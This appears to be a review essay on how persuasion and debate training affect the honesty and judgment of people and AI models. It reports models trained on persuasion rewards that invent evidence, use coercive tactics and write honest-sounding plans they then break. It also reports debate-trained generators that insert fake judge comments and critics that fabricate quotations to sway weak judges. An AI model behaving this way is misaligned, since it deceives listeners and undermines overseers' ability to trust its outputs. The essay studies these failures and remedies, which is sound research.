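Atsushi Ueshima, Hugo Mercier and Tatsuya Kameda separated the two in *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions* (2021). Their 322 participants decided how to divide money among *other* people, choosing among the most equal division, the one with the highest total and the one that gave the most to whoever got least (called maximin). To use invented numbers, three strangers might receive 4, 4 and 4 (the most equal), 1, 12 and 17 (the highest total), or 5, 8 and 11 (maximin).

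Participants chose, then either thought about similar decisions alone or discussed them in pairs, and then chose again individually. After discussion, they made more maximin choices and fewer egalitarian ones. Thinking alone did not have this effect. The conversations focused on the worst-off person. Ueshima (2019) had predicted the shift toward maximin, arguing that many people choose equality as a rough way of protecting the worst off, and so should change their minds when a partner points out that a less equal division leaves the poorest person with 5 instead of 4.

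This is probably the best human evidence for the hopeful prediction. People exchanged reasons that drew attention to the person with the most at stake, and their later individual choices reflected that attention. But the participants had no money of their own at stake and no assigned position to defend. The rich members in the French experiment did have something to lose, and their new concern for the poor mostly ended when the group disbanded.

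### Groups facing moral dilemmas

Discussion doesn't always favor the worst off. In work included in her doctoral thesis, Keshmirian asked people to judge dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would benefit the greatest number. They judged each dilemma alone, then in a group of four or five, then alone again. Groups accepted breaking the rule more often than their members had individually, but the members largely went back to their earlier views when they judged alone again.

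A group might accept breaking a rule because it cares more about the benefits, because it cares less about the rule, or because it is more willing to act at all. Rokosz and colleagues (2025) set out to separate these explanations in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*. The method uses several versions of each dilemma. In some the benefits of acting outweigh the costs, and in others they don't. In some a moral rule forbids the action, and in others a rule requires it. The pattern of answers across versions then shows how strongly people respond to consequences and to rules, and whether they just prefer doing nothing. Groups responded more strongly than individuals to consequences, but did not differ in the other two respects. (Groups of AI models also become more accepting of such violations, *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports, though apparently for different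 reasons.)

Preparing to justify oneself had a different effect. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) applied the same method to individuals. In their first experiment, 165 people judged 48 dilemmas. Half were told to think of reasons for their answers and that they would have to justify some of those answers at the end, while the others were told to go with their gut. Across this and two further experiments, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but had no consistent effect on their sensitivity to consequences. The timing matters here too, because in earlier studies cited by Ng and colleagues, people who decided first and then evaluated reasons for or against their choice rarely changed their minds.

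Discussing a dilemma in a group increased attention to consequences, while preparing to justify an answer increased attention to rules. Either focus could be impartial, since people who count everyone equally can still disagree about what that requires. Together with the studies of sharing money, these experiments suggest that giving reasons does not push people toward any single moral principle. Finding that an AI model became more utilitarian or more rule-based after training would not by itself show that it became more impartial.

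### Applying this to AI training

In these experiments, a rich group member wants to keep the money, and a person held accountable wants to avoid embarrassment. A model gains nothing from how the clinic's budget is divided, so in that respect it resembles the middle member, whose views changed and stayed changed. But training on acceptance rewards the model for winning, and wanting to win was enough to change what the debaters believed, even though they too had no personal stake in most motions.

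Concern for reputation is a weaker guide to what a model will do. Much of the even-handed thinking in the accountability experiments seems to have occurred because people feared being caught out by a listener. This pressure applies to a model only to the extent that its reward falls when a listener catches it out. Developers could recreate some of the experiments' conditions by varying the judges, giving them time to check facts, and scoring the reasoning before the model has settled on an answer. They would have to build these conditions into the training, because asking for a justification does not create them.

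The studies were also short. Ferreira's groups chatted for ten minutes, and the tournaments lasted two days. Training can repeat the same pressure many thousands of times and changes the model itself, so small effects in people could become large ones in a model. The effects also might not appear in a model, because learning which arguments win may change a model differently from how coming to believe a case changes a debater. Lawyers and politicians persuade for decades, but they choose those careers, so it is hard to tell how the work has changed them.

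The designs of these experiments carry over to AI models more easily than the results do. Developers could take two copies of the same model and train one to argue for closing a town's dialysis unit and the other to argue for keeping it open. They could then give both copies the same patient records, with no audience and no reward for either answer, and ask them to estimate the medical risks and divide the budget. If the copies disagreed, the training would have changed their judgments as well as their arguments. Testing each copy on another town with different patients would show whether the change lasted.

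## Models trained to change an audience's mind

Researchers have rewarded AI models for changing minds in simulated courtrooms, shops and elections, and have tuned models to persuade real people about politics. The models usually became more persuasive and less honest. Wen and colleagues (2024) had already found that language models trained on human feedback can learn to mislead people, and Williams and colleagues (2025) had found targeted manipulation and deception in models optimized for user feedback. The newer experiments also show which tactics the reward strengthens and how well some remedies work.

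### Inventing evidence at the Old Bailey

The courtroom experiment described earlier has a useful feature. The prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence from a historical trial, so any witness or document missing from the list is an invention. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Boyi Wei and colleagues trained small open models, mainly Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 trials and tested them on another 100. They told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. The full reward was

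r = (b₃ − b₀) + 0.1f,

where b₀ is the juror's starting belief that the defendant is guilty, b₃ is that belief after the third exchange, and f is a score for writing the answer in the right format. The evidence list plays no part in it.

After 100 training steps, Qwen3-4B raised stubborn jurors' belief in guilt by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49. These jurors started at 10%, so they ended up about 96% sure of guilt. Qwen3-8B's average shift rose from 37 points to 86. Meanwhile, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Nearly every argument to a stubborn juror contained at least one invented claim, compared with 73% of arguments to jurors who started neutral.

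One trial concerned a bag of clothes stolen from a sailor. A constable had found the clothes under a bed. After the first exchange, the juror was 45% sure of guilt and pointed out that there was no eyewitness or confession. The trained model noted this gap in its written working, then used its next speech to cite a handwritten note from one of the defendants ("I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell.") and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the list, and the video could not have existed because all the trials in the collection took place before 1914.

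The model listened for objections, as an impartial speaker would, but it did so to find out what to invent, much as the rival prediction would suggest. A more demanding listener made things worse, probably because stubborn jurors wanted decisive proof that the real evidence often couldn't supply.

The jurors could not easily resist the prosecutor because they could not see the evidence list, the researchers had told them that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defense lawyer. Training models through debate is based on adding such an opponent. The experiment is therefore most informative about trusting listeners who cannot check what they hear, like the clinic's patients with the invented grant.

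The habit of inventing claims carried over to other persuasion tasks. Without further training, the models played a seller persuading someone to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient with low energy. Both models invented substantially more claims than they had before the courtroom training, and Qwen3-8B's total more than doubled. They had evidently learned something broader than courtroom tricks, though they still had an audience to persuade in each task.

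### Honest arguments also paid

Wei and colleagues sorted persuasive tactics into 42 kinds and classed 11 of them as misaligned. Some of these distort the facts, for example by giving false information or misrepresenting real evidence. Others are coercive, such as making threats, posing as an official, or telling the juror what probability to hold. Training increased the number of different misaligned tactics used in each trial by more than 25%.

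This may understate the change, because the list of acceptable tactics includes time pressure and appeals to guilt and fear, which can also be manipulative.

The researchers then analyzed 8,800 courtroom exchanges to see which tactics were associated with a higher final belief in guilt, adjusting for differences between cases, models and instructions. Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations. But logical appeals and some other acceptable tactics were also associated with higher belief.

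Inventing evidence has a practical advantage in persuasion training, even though the training does not reward dishonesty as such. A model can invent a confession in any trial, but it can make a sound argument only from what the constable found.

### Whether the model recognized its inventions

A false claim is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. To test whether the models knew, the researchers collected invented claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, and asked all three versions of the model whether each claim was true of the case. Sometimes they supplied only the case background and the evidence. At other times they returned the model to the point in the trial just before the claim, and had the judge interrupt with a question that the model was required to answer truthfully.

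Later fabrications were easier to recognize as false, perhaps because they included anachronisms such as surveillance video in the Victorian era. But on a fixed set of claims, later versions of the model did worse, accepting more of them as true. The models also made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when not in that role.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the inventions were hallucinations, meaning the model failed to detect that the evidence did not support them. This resembles how human debaters came to believe the side they had been assigned, but the resemblance is only suggestive, because a model playing the prosecutor might label a claim true for the same reason it invented it. The answers to questions asked outside the role are better evidence. If the models answered those questions as well as they could, persuasion training had damaged both their judgment of evidence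 and their honesty in presenting it.

As a remedy, the researchers added training examples that taught the models to spot fabrications. The models became almost perfect at this but still used about as many misaligned tactics as before. This result fits philosophers' warning that knowing what a good argument requires does not supply a motive to give one.

### Why penalties worked better than instructions

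The researchers also gave the prosecutor definitions of all 42 tactics and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before persuasion training, these instructions reduced the number of misaligned tactics per trial by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. First training the models to imitate clean arguments written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini brought the reductions to 45.1% and 16.4%. Once the models were rewarded for moving the juror, they quickly went back to the forbidden tactics, although the models trained on the clean arguments still did somewhat better.

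While reasoning about the trial of a horse dealer accused of assaulting an attorney, one model listed the forbidden tactics and wrote that it would make no false claims. It then cited a threatening letter that did not exist. Someone who read only this plan would have thought the model was following the rules.

Penalties were more effective. The researchers changed the reward to

r = (b₃ − b₀) + 0.1f − 0.3n,

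where n is the number of different misaligned tactics that an AI auditor found. Suppose an invented confession would raise the juror's belief from 0.45 to 0.85, while an honest argument would raise it to 0.60. Under the original reward, the confession earns 0.40 and the honest argument 0.15. The penalty cuts the confession's reward to 0.10, so the honest argument now earns more. Instructions leave the original rewards in place, so each training step pushes the model toward the confession, whatever it has been told.

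After 200 steps with the penalty, misaligned tactics had fallen by 56.7% for Qwen3-4B and 55.3% for Qwen3-8B. When the models also started from the clean arguments, the reductions were 72.1% and 60.5%. The penalty also limited gains in persuasiveness. With the penalty alone, the average shift in the juror's belief rose by only 27.3% for Qwen3-4B, compared with about 75% when that model trained with the basic instructions and no penalty. Adding the clean arguments increased these gains, particularly for Qwen3-8B, whose shift rose by 48.5% instead of 26%.

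Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive tactics. Distortions proved harder to remove, possibly because the penalty counts the kinds of tactic used rather than each use. A prosecutor who invents six documents receives the same penalty as one who invents a single document. A penalty for each false claim might work better.

The auditor is a weak point in this approach, since a model can reduce its penalty by learning what the auditor misses. Doctoral students checked the auditor's verdicts on 30 trials, including some from models trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of them. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and longer training would give a model more opportunity to learn what the auditor misses.

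### Twenty listeners and a majority vote

The Old Bailey prosecutor faced one juror at a time. A wider audience might do more to keep a speaker honest, and El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on the choices of 20 simulated listeners. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played all of them, using a different character description for each. (One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.)

The speakers, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The researchers instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. For each item, a model wrote competing messages and every listener chose one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the message the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it. In a second version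 of the training, the model also learned to predict the listeners' comments.

In each setting, GPT-4o checked the models' messages about 1,024 new items for side effects. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem. The last column gives the relative change from before training to after training on both choices and comments.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments | Relative change |
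|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | +39.6% |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | +14.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | +26.8% |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | +26.2% |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | +11.9% |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 | +8.5% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | +188.6% |
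| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | −28.9% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | +16.3% |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 | +39.8% |

The relative changes can sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media was an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. GPT-4o counted a post as disinformation only if it included numbers or quantities that weren't in the source. One post, for example, raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language meant charged phrases such as "take back", which are not necessarily dishonest.

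Still, the rates rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the untrained models, although a few of the increases were no larger than the variation between repeated checks. Both exceptions were for Llama's disinformation on social media. Llama invented fewer numbers after training, yet listeners preferred its new posts to its old ones, so a model can become more popular without becoming less accurate. Llama had started with by far the higher rate, so perhaps it could gain more by dropping invented numbers than by adding them.

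The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with listeners described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language increased in every comparison, and misrepresentation in sales rose. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

### Why a varied audience did not prevent deception

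The variety of this audience was little help because all the listeners, brave or timid, saw only the messages. Without the product descriptions, biographies or articles, they had no way to catch a false claim. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

These shoppers also lacked the opposed interests that keep a speaker honest in Farrell and Gibbons's model. An attractive feature pleases most of them, so adding shoppers mainly increases the number of people to please.

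The majority also decided which message won. If 11 listeners preferred an inflammatory campaign statement and 9 hated it, the model learned to imitate that statement just as if all 20 had liked it. Listeners had to choose one of the messages, so even when both contained a made-up claim, the model still learned from one of them.

The listeners may also not have differed much, since a single AI model played them all and probably had the same weaknesses in each role. Rewarding the lowest group score would have given the outvoted listeners more influence, but it would not have exposed the unsupported claim about silicone. El and Zou suggest that real people might do better, because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabricated information.

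### Conversations with real people

The problem also occurred with real people, even though they know things that the simulated listeners could not look up. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them of it. The experiments covered 707 political issues, and a typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

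Researchers tried two main ways of making models more persuasive after their ordinary training. In one, a model learned to imitate conversations drawn from 9,000 of the most persuasive in an earlier experiment. In the other, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The conversing model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest. Because this second method selects among the conversing model's replies without changing the model, it shows which replies a reward for persuasion favors, but not how training on thousands of such rewards would affect a model's values.

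Filtering increased the average effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. Imitation produced no significant gain. Filtering added only 0.6 points for the leading commercial models of the time, which started from a higher baseline of 9.8. The largest gain the researchers report from any training method was 51%.

Imitation may not fail in every setting. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read political texts, most of them written by AI models. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments made its texts moderately more effective, but further training on pairs of better and worse arguments did not improve them. The researchers had first trained their model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text, and readers could not reply to it.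 Either difference might explain why imitation worked here.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information. Models moved opinion by 10.6 points when told to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Focusing on facts also worked better than storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average.

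This partly supports the hopeful prediction, since people seem to respond to evidence, or at least to what looks like evidence. But the additional claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that fact-checking rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Filtering replies for persuasiveness also lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Imitating successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't make them more persuasive.

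However, the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, and they look like a byproduct of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but not more persuasive. Across the experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

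In the courtroom results, by contrast, inventing evidence was associated with greater success. This is probably because an honest prosecutor has only a short list of evidence to use, while there are plenty of true things to say about most political issues. A penalty on false claims might therefore weaken a political persuader less than it weakened the prosecutor, provided the model could find enough accurate claims to replace the false ones.

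The inaccuracy is substantial, even though it is a byproduct. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive options would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Changed opinions can also last, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month in one experiment.

### Rewarding accurate beliefs

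A persuader can also improve what its listeners believe. Their openness to argument can help or harm them, depending on whether the persuader argues for the right answer. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested this with AI models as listeners. GPT-4o answered 56% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly before any persuasion, 94% after three rounds of persuasion toward the right answers, and 27% after three rounds toward wrong answers. Bozdag and colleagues (2026) describe the danger in the title of their paper, *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs*.

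Most persuasion training does not reward moving the audience toward the truth. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small Llama model to move another model toward endorsing a given claim on a seven-point scale. Training raised its average gain over three rounds of conversation from 0.21 to 0.38, and made it more persuasive with two kinds of listener it had not trained against. Cheng and You interpret this as learning information design, or choosing what to reveal to influence a decision. The trained model gave listeners more information and expressed its confidence more carefully, though the reward was the same whether the claim was true or false.

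*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a way to make such training more effective by estimating the listener's underlying belief during the conversation and rewarding the persuader for shifting it. This worked substantially better than rewarding only the final outcome, and the trained model learned to diagnose the listener's position before acting on it. A good doctor uses this skill to help a patient, but a prosecutor can also use it to win over a juror who wants a confession.

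Developers could reward accuracy directly when they know the right answer. Let t be the true size of the clinic's budget shortfall, b₀ a patient's estimate before reading the explanation, and b₁ the estimate afterward. The reward could be

r = |b₀ − t| − |b₁ − t|,

which is how much closer the patient has come to the truth. Suppose the shortfall is £200,000 and the patient's first guess is £120,000. An honest explanation that brings the estimate to £190,000 earns 80,000 − 10,000 = 70,000. The invented grant persuades the patient that there is no shortfall, and earns 80,000 − 200,000 = −120,000. The lie that won over every group now has the lowest reward.

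This works for the size of the shortfall because developers can check it against the clinic's accounts, but no accounts can show how much a Saturday session should count against a dialysis machine. A model could also give every patient the correct figure without mentioning who would lose treatment, so developers would have to choose the questions as carefully as they checked the answers.

### An honest advocate is still an advocate

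These experiments measure honesty, accuracy or tactics, but not whether a model gives equal weight to everyone's interests. A model can be honest without being impartial. After training with the penalty, Qwen3-4B returned as prosecutor to the trial over the sailor's clothes. The penalty had made it more honest. In its first two speeches it relied on what the constable had seen and heard, with no handwritten note or video, and the juror's belief in guilt still reached 0.82. But it was still trying to get a conviction, and it left out the testimony of one defendant's wife, who said that she had put the bag in the front room and did not know how it had reached the back room.

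The researchers asked the model to argue for one side, so its one-sidedness is no evidence of partial values. Lawyers also argue for one side at work and may be fair in the rest of their lives. The populist language in the election experiment is more relevant to impartiality, because statements that set "the people" against an enemy tend to dismiss some of those affected. But counting charged phrases is a crude way to measure how a speaker weighs people's interests.

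To test the prosecutor's values, researchers would again have to remove the audience and the reward, this time to see whether arguing for convictions had made the model more likely to believe that defendants are guilty. The test of invented claims is a start, and its results are not encouraging, but recognizing a false statement is a much narrower task than judging a case fairly.

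## Models trained to win debates

The prosecutor in the courtroom experiments had no opponent, so nobody told the juror that the surveillance video did not exist. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a form of training called debate, in which two AI models argue for conflicting answers before a judge. One model loses whatever reward the other gains, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In experiments since then, debate has given better results than persuasion training without an opponent, though much depends on the judge.

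### How a debate is meant to reach the truth

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes debate as a process in which the debaters focus on flaws until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge. Suppose one model tells the clinic's director that the budget can cover both the Saturday session and the dialysis machine, and a second model says it can't. The first lists the clinic's income, and the second disputes only the regional grant. The first then has to say which office awarded the grant, and the second disputes that too. The director can now settle the matter with one phone call, without auditing the budget.

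The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A debater who invents a grant must also invent an office, a date and a payment, and the opponent can win by showing that any one of them is false. If the assumption holds, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training a model only to win will teach it to be honest.

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a mathematical argument. A judge who can make only quick checks can still verify the solution to a hard puzzle once somebody supplies it. With enough rounds between ideal debaters, the same judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that proving the honest debater has a winning strategy doesn't prove that training will find it.

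Real judges and debaters also fall short of the ideal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) discusses judges who start out biased, debaters who bribe or threaten the judge, and debaters who agree not to expose each other. Such agreements are mainly a danger when both debaters can gain at once, which is a good reason to make one side's gain the other's loss.

### When an honest debater cannot find the flaw

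In 2020, Barnes described a more basic difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many plausible parts that an honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find which part is false. For example, a debater might argue that a dialysis machine is safe because 50 of the 99 published studies found it safe, when only 49 did. To be sure of finding the misreported study, the opponent would have to check all 50.

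*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One model, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The estimator can express doubt about the studies without knowing which one is wrong. This works when small errors in the parts don't overturn the conclusion. But as Li and colleagues explain, the guarantee holds on average, not for each question, and the estimator's best strategy can depend in complicated ways on what the prover does. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to debate this way on long reading tasks. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still reported misaligned incentives.

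Li and colleagues propose letting the opponent win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Under this rule, a debater who relies on 50 studies out of 99 loses, because a single mistake would reverse the conclusion. Suppose the debater claims that 66 of the 99 studies support the machine. If a majority does not support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has more than a one in four chance of picking a false one.

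The debate then moves to that study, which may itself rest on many smaller claims. If the opponent has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false claim at each of d levels, its chance of ending on a false claim that the judge can check is at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the probability of catching the lie in one debate is 1/64. Repeating the debate 191 times would raise it to about 95%. With 99 claims at each level, checking everything would mean examining nearly a million claims. For problems that can be divided up in this way, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

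The proof assumes that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Even a judge who is right about almost everything offers little protection if a debater can steer the argument toward the questions the judge gets wrong.

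Lechner and colleagues show that such errors can also multiply during learning. When a program learns in the ordinary way, by predicting answers and being told whether they were right, k pieces of wrong feedback eventually cause about k extra mistakes. For debate, they construct cases in which k wrong verdicts cause on the order of d × k mistakes, where d is the number the program would have made with a perfect judge and can be arbitrarily large. They also describe problems that opposed debaters can never learn, but that debaters who raise objections in good faith can learn after a limited number of mistakes. However, this cooperation relies on good faith, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

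### Selecting and training debaters to win

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the central assumption with language models. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Two models that could read the story argued over three rounds, one for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Software marked which of the models' quotations appeared in the text.

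The comparison condition was consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the model. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
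| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, as Irving and colleagues had assumed.

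This method selected among arguments without changing the models. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama3-8B, by having it debate copies of itself about similar stories. The model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training made it more likely to produce the speech in each pair that left an AI judge more confident in that side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to convince the same judge brought no such improvement.

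Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches from two consultants together, each arguing for a different answer without having seen the other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so much of debate's benefit seems to have come from hearing a case for both answers, and less of it from rebuttal. But the judge still did not become more accurate as the consultants became more skilled.

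Both experiments gave honest debaters an important advantage because the judge could tell real quotations from invented ones. A fabrication like the clinic's invented grant was therefore easy to spot.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a long training run on a harder task. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) A generator solved competition-style mathematics problems, a critic argued that each solution was wrong, and a judge decided whether the final answer was right. One language model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both generator and critic and learned from both roles. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training.

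The judge voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic's was the remainder, apart from penalties for faulty formatting or excess length. If six of the eight votes went to the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers compared this generator with one that faced the judge without a critic and one whose reward came directly from the answer key.

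| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also hears a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key ((74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45), though this is only about two points. The larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but with one, its accuracy stayed close to its highest level. Developers usually use an AI judge because they have no answer key, so they can't tell when to stop training, and avoiding this collapse matters more to them than the two points.

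To detect hacking, the researchers measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, while TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. In an invented example, a judge sees 74 right answers and 26 wrong ones, and accepts 70 of the right and 6 of the wrong, which gives it a score of 0.73. If the generator then learns to persuade it to accept 73 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, the generator's average reward rises from 0.76 to 0.93, and the judge's score falls to 0.37. In the experiment, the judge's score declined steadily when the generator had no critic and held up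 much longer when it had one.

The generator trained without a critic learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator trained with a critic did not learn to insert fake comments, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

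In early trials, the critic began writing much longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

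They had also told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding lowered its reward. In another test, they told the generator to give wrong answers, and it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. In both cases, as with the prosecutor, the reward overrode the instructions.

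The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. Letting the generator reply raised accuracy considerably, to nearly what the stronger judge had achieved without a reply. However, the replies included capital letters and accusations against the critic, not just reasoned argument.

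Part of the problem is that judges can be hard to convince of the truth. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for correctly saying whether a solution was right. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent.

Another result is evidence against the hope that models will learn sound reasoning more easily than their listeners' weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. A generator rewarded according to the answer key did well on those problems but much worse on new ones, while a generator rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward on new problems. The researchers suggest that the judge has much the same weakness on every problem, whereas each problem requires different mathematics. The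 weaknesses of a varied human audience would be harder to learn than those of one small model, though flattery probably works on most people.

### When a critic helps

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). The generator became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the hacking got worse. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting how long it could reason. The easier problems may also have contributed to the spurious objections, because a critic that must attack every solution has few real errors to point out when most solutions are right.

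In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer. They tested only whether the critic helped a weaker model judge answers to code and logic problems, and did not train any models. They used a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy in three of five pairs of models, and made no clear difference in the other two.

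In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just reporting that the critic had objected. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers, and a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit. The researchers treat this explanation of the successes as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and concluded that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

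Some judges fail even when the honest debater argues well. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) analyzes 24 debates that an AI judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other 12 were about general knowledge. In half of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited its answer. This second kind of failure is especially worrying for a question like "Is this plan fair?", which can be interpreted in many ways.

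### Human judges and AI judges

Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They first recorded which of two statements each judge believed. About half the people started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for assigned statements, and the judge chose again. Five such experiments involved 507 people. The AI judges in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

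| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

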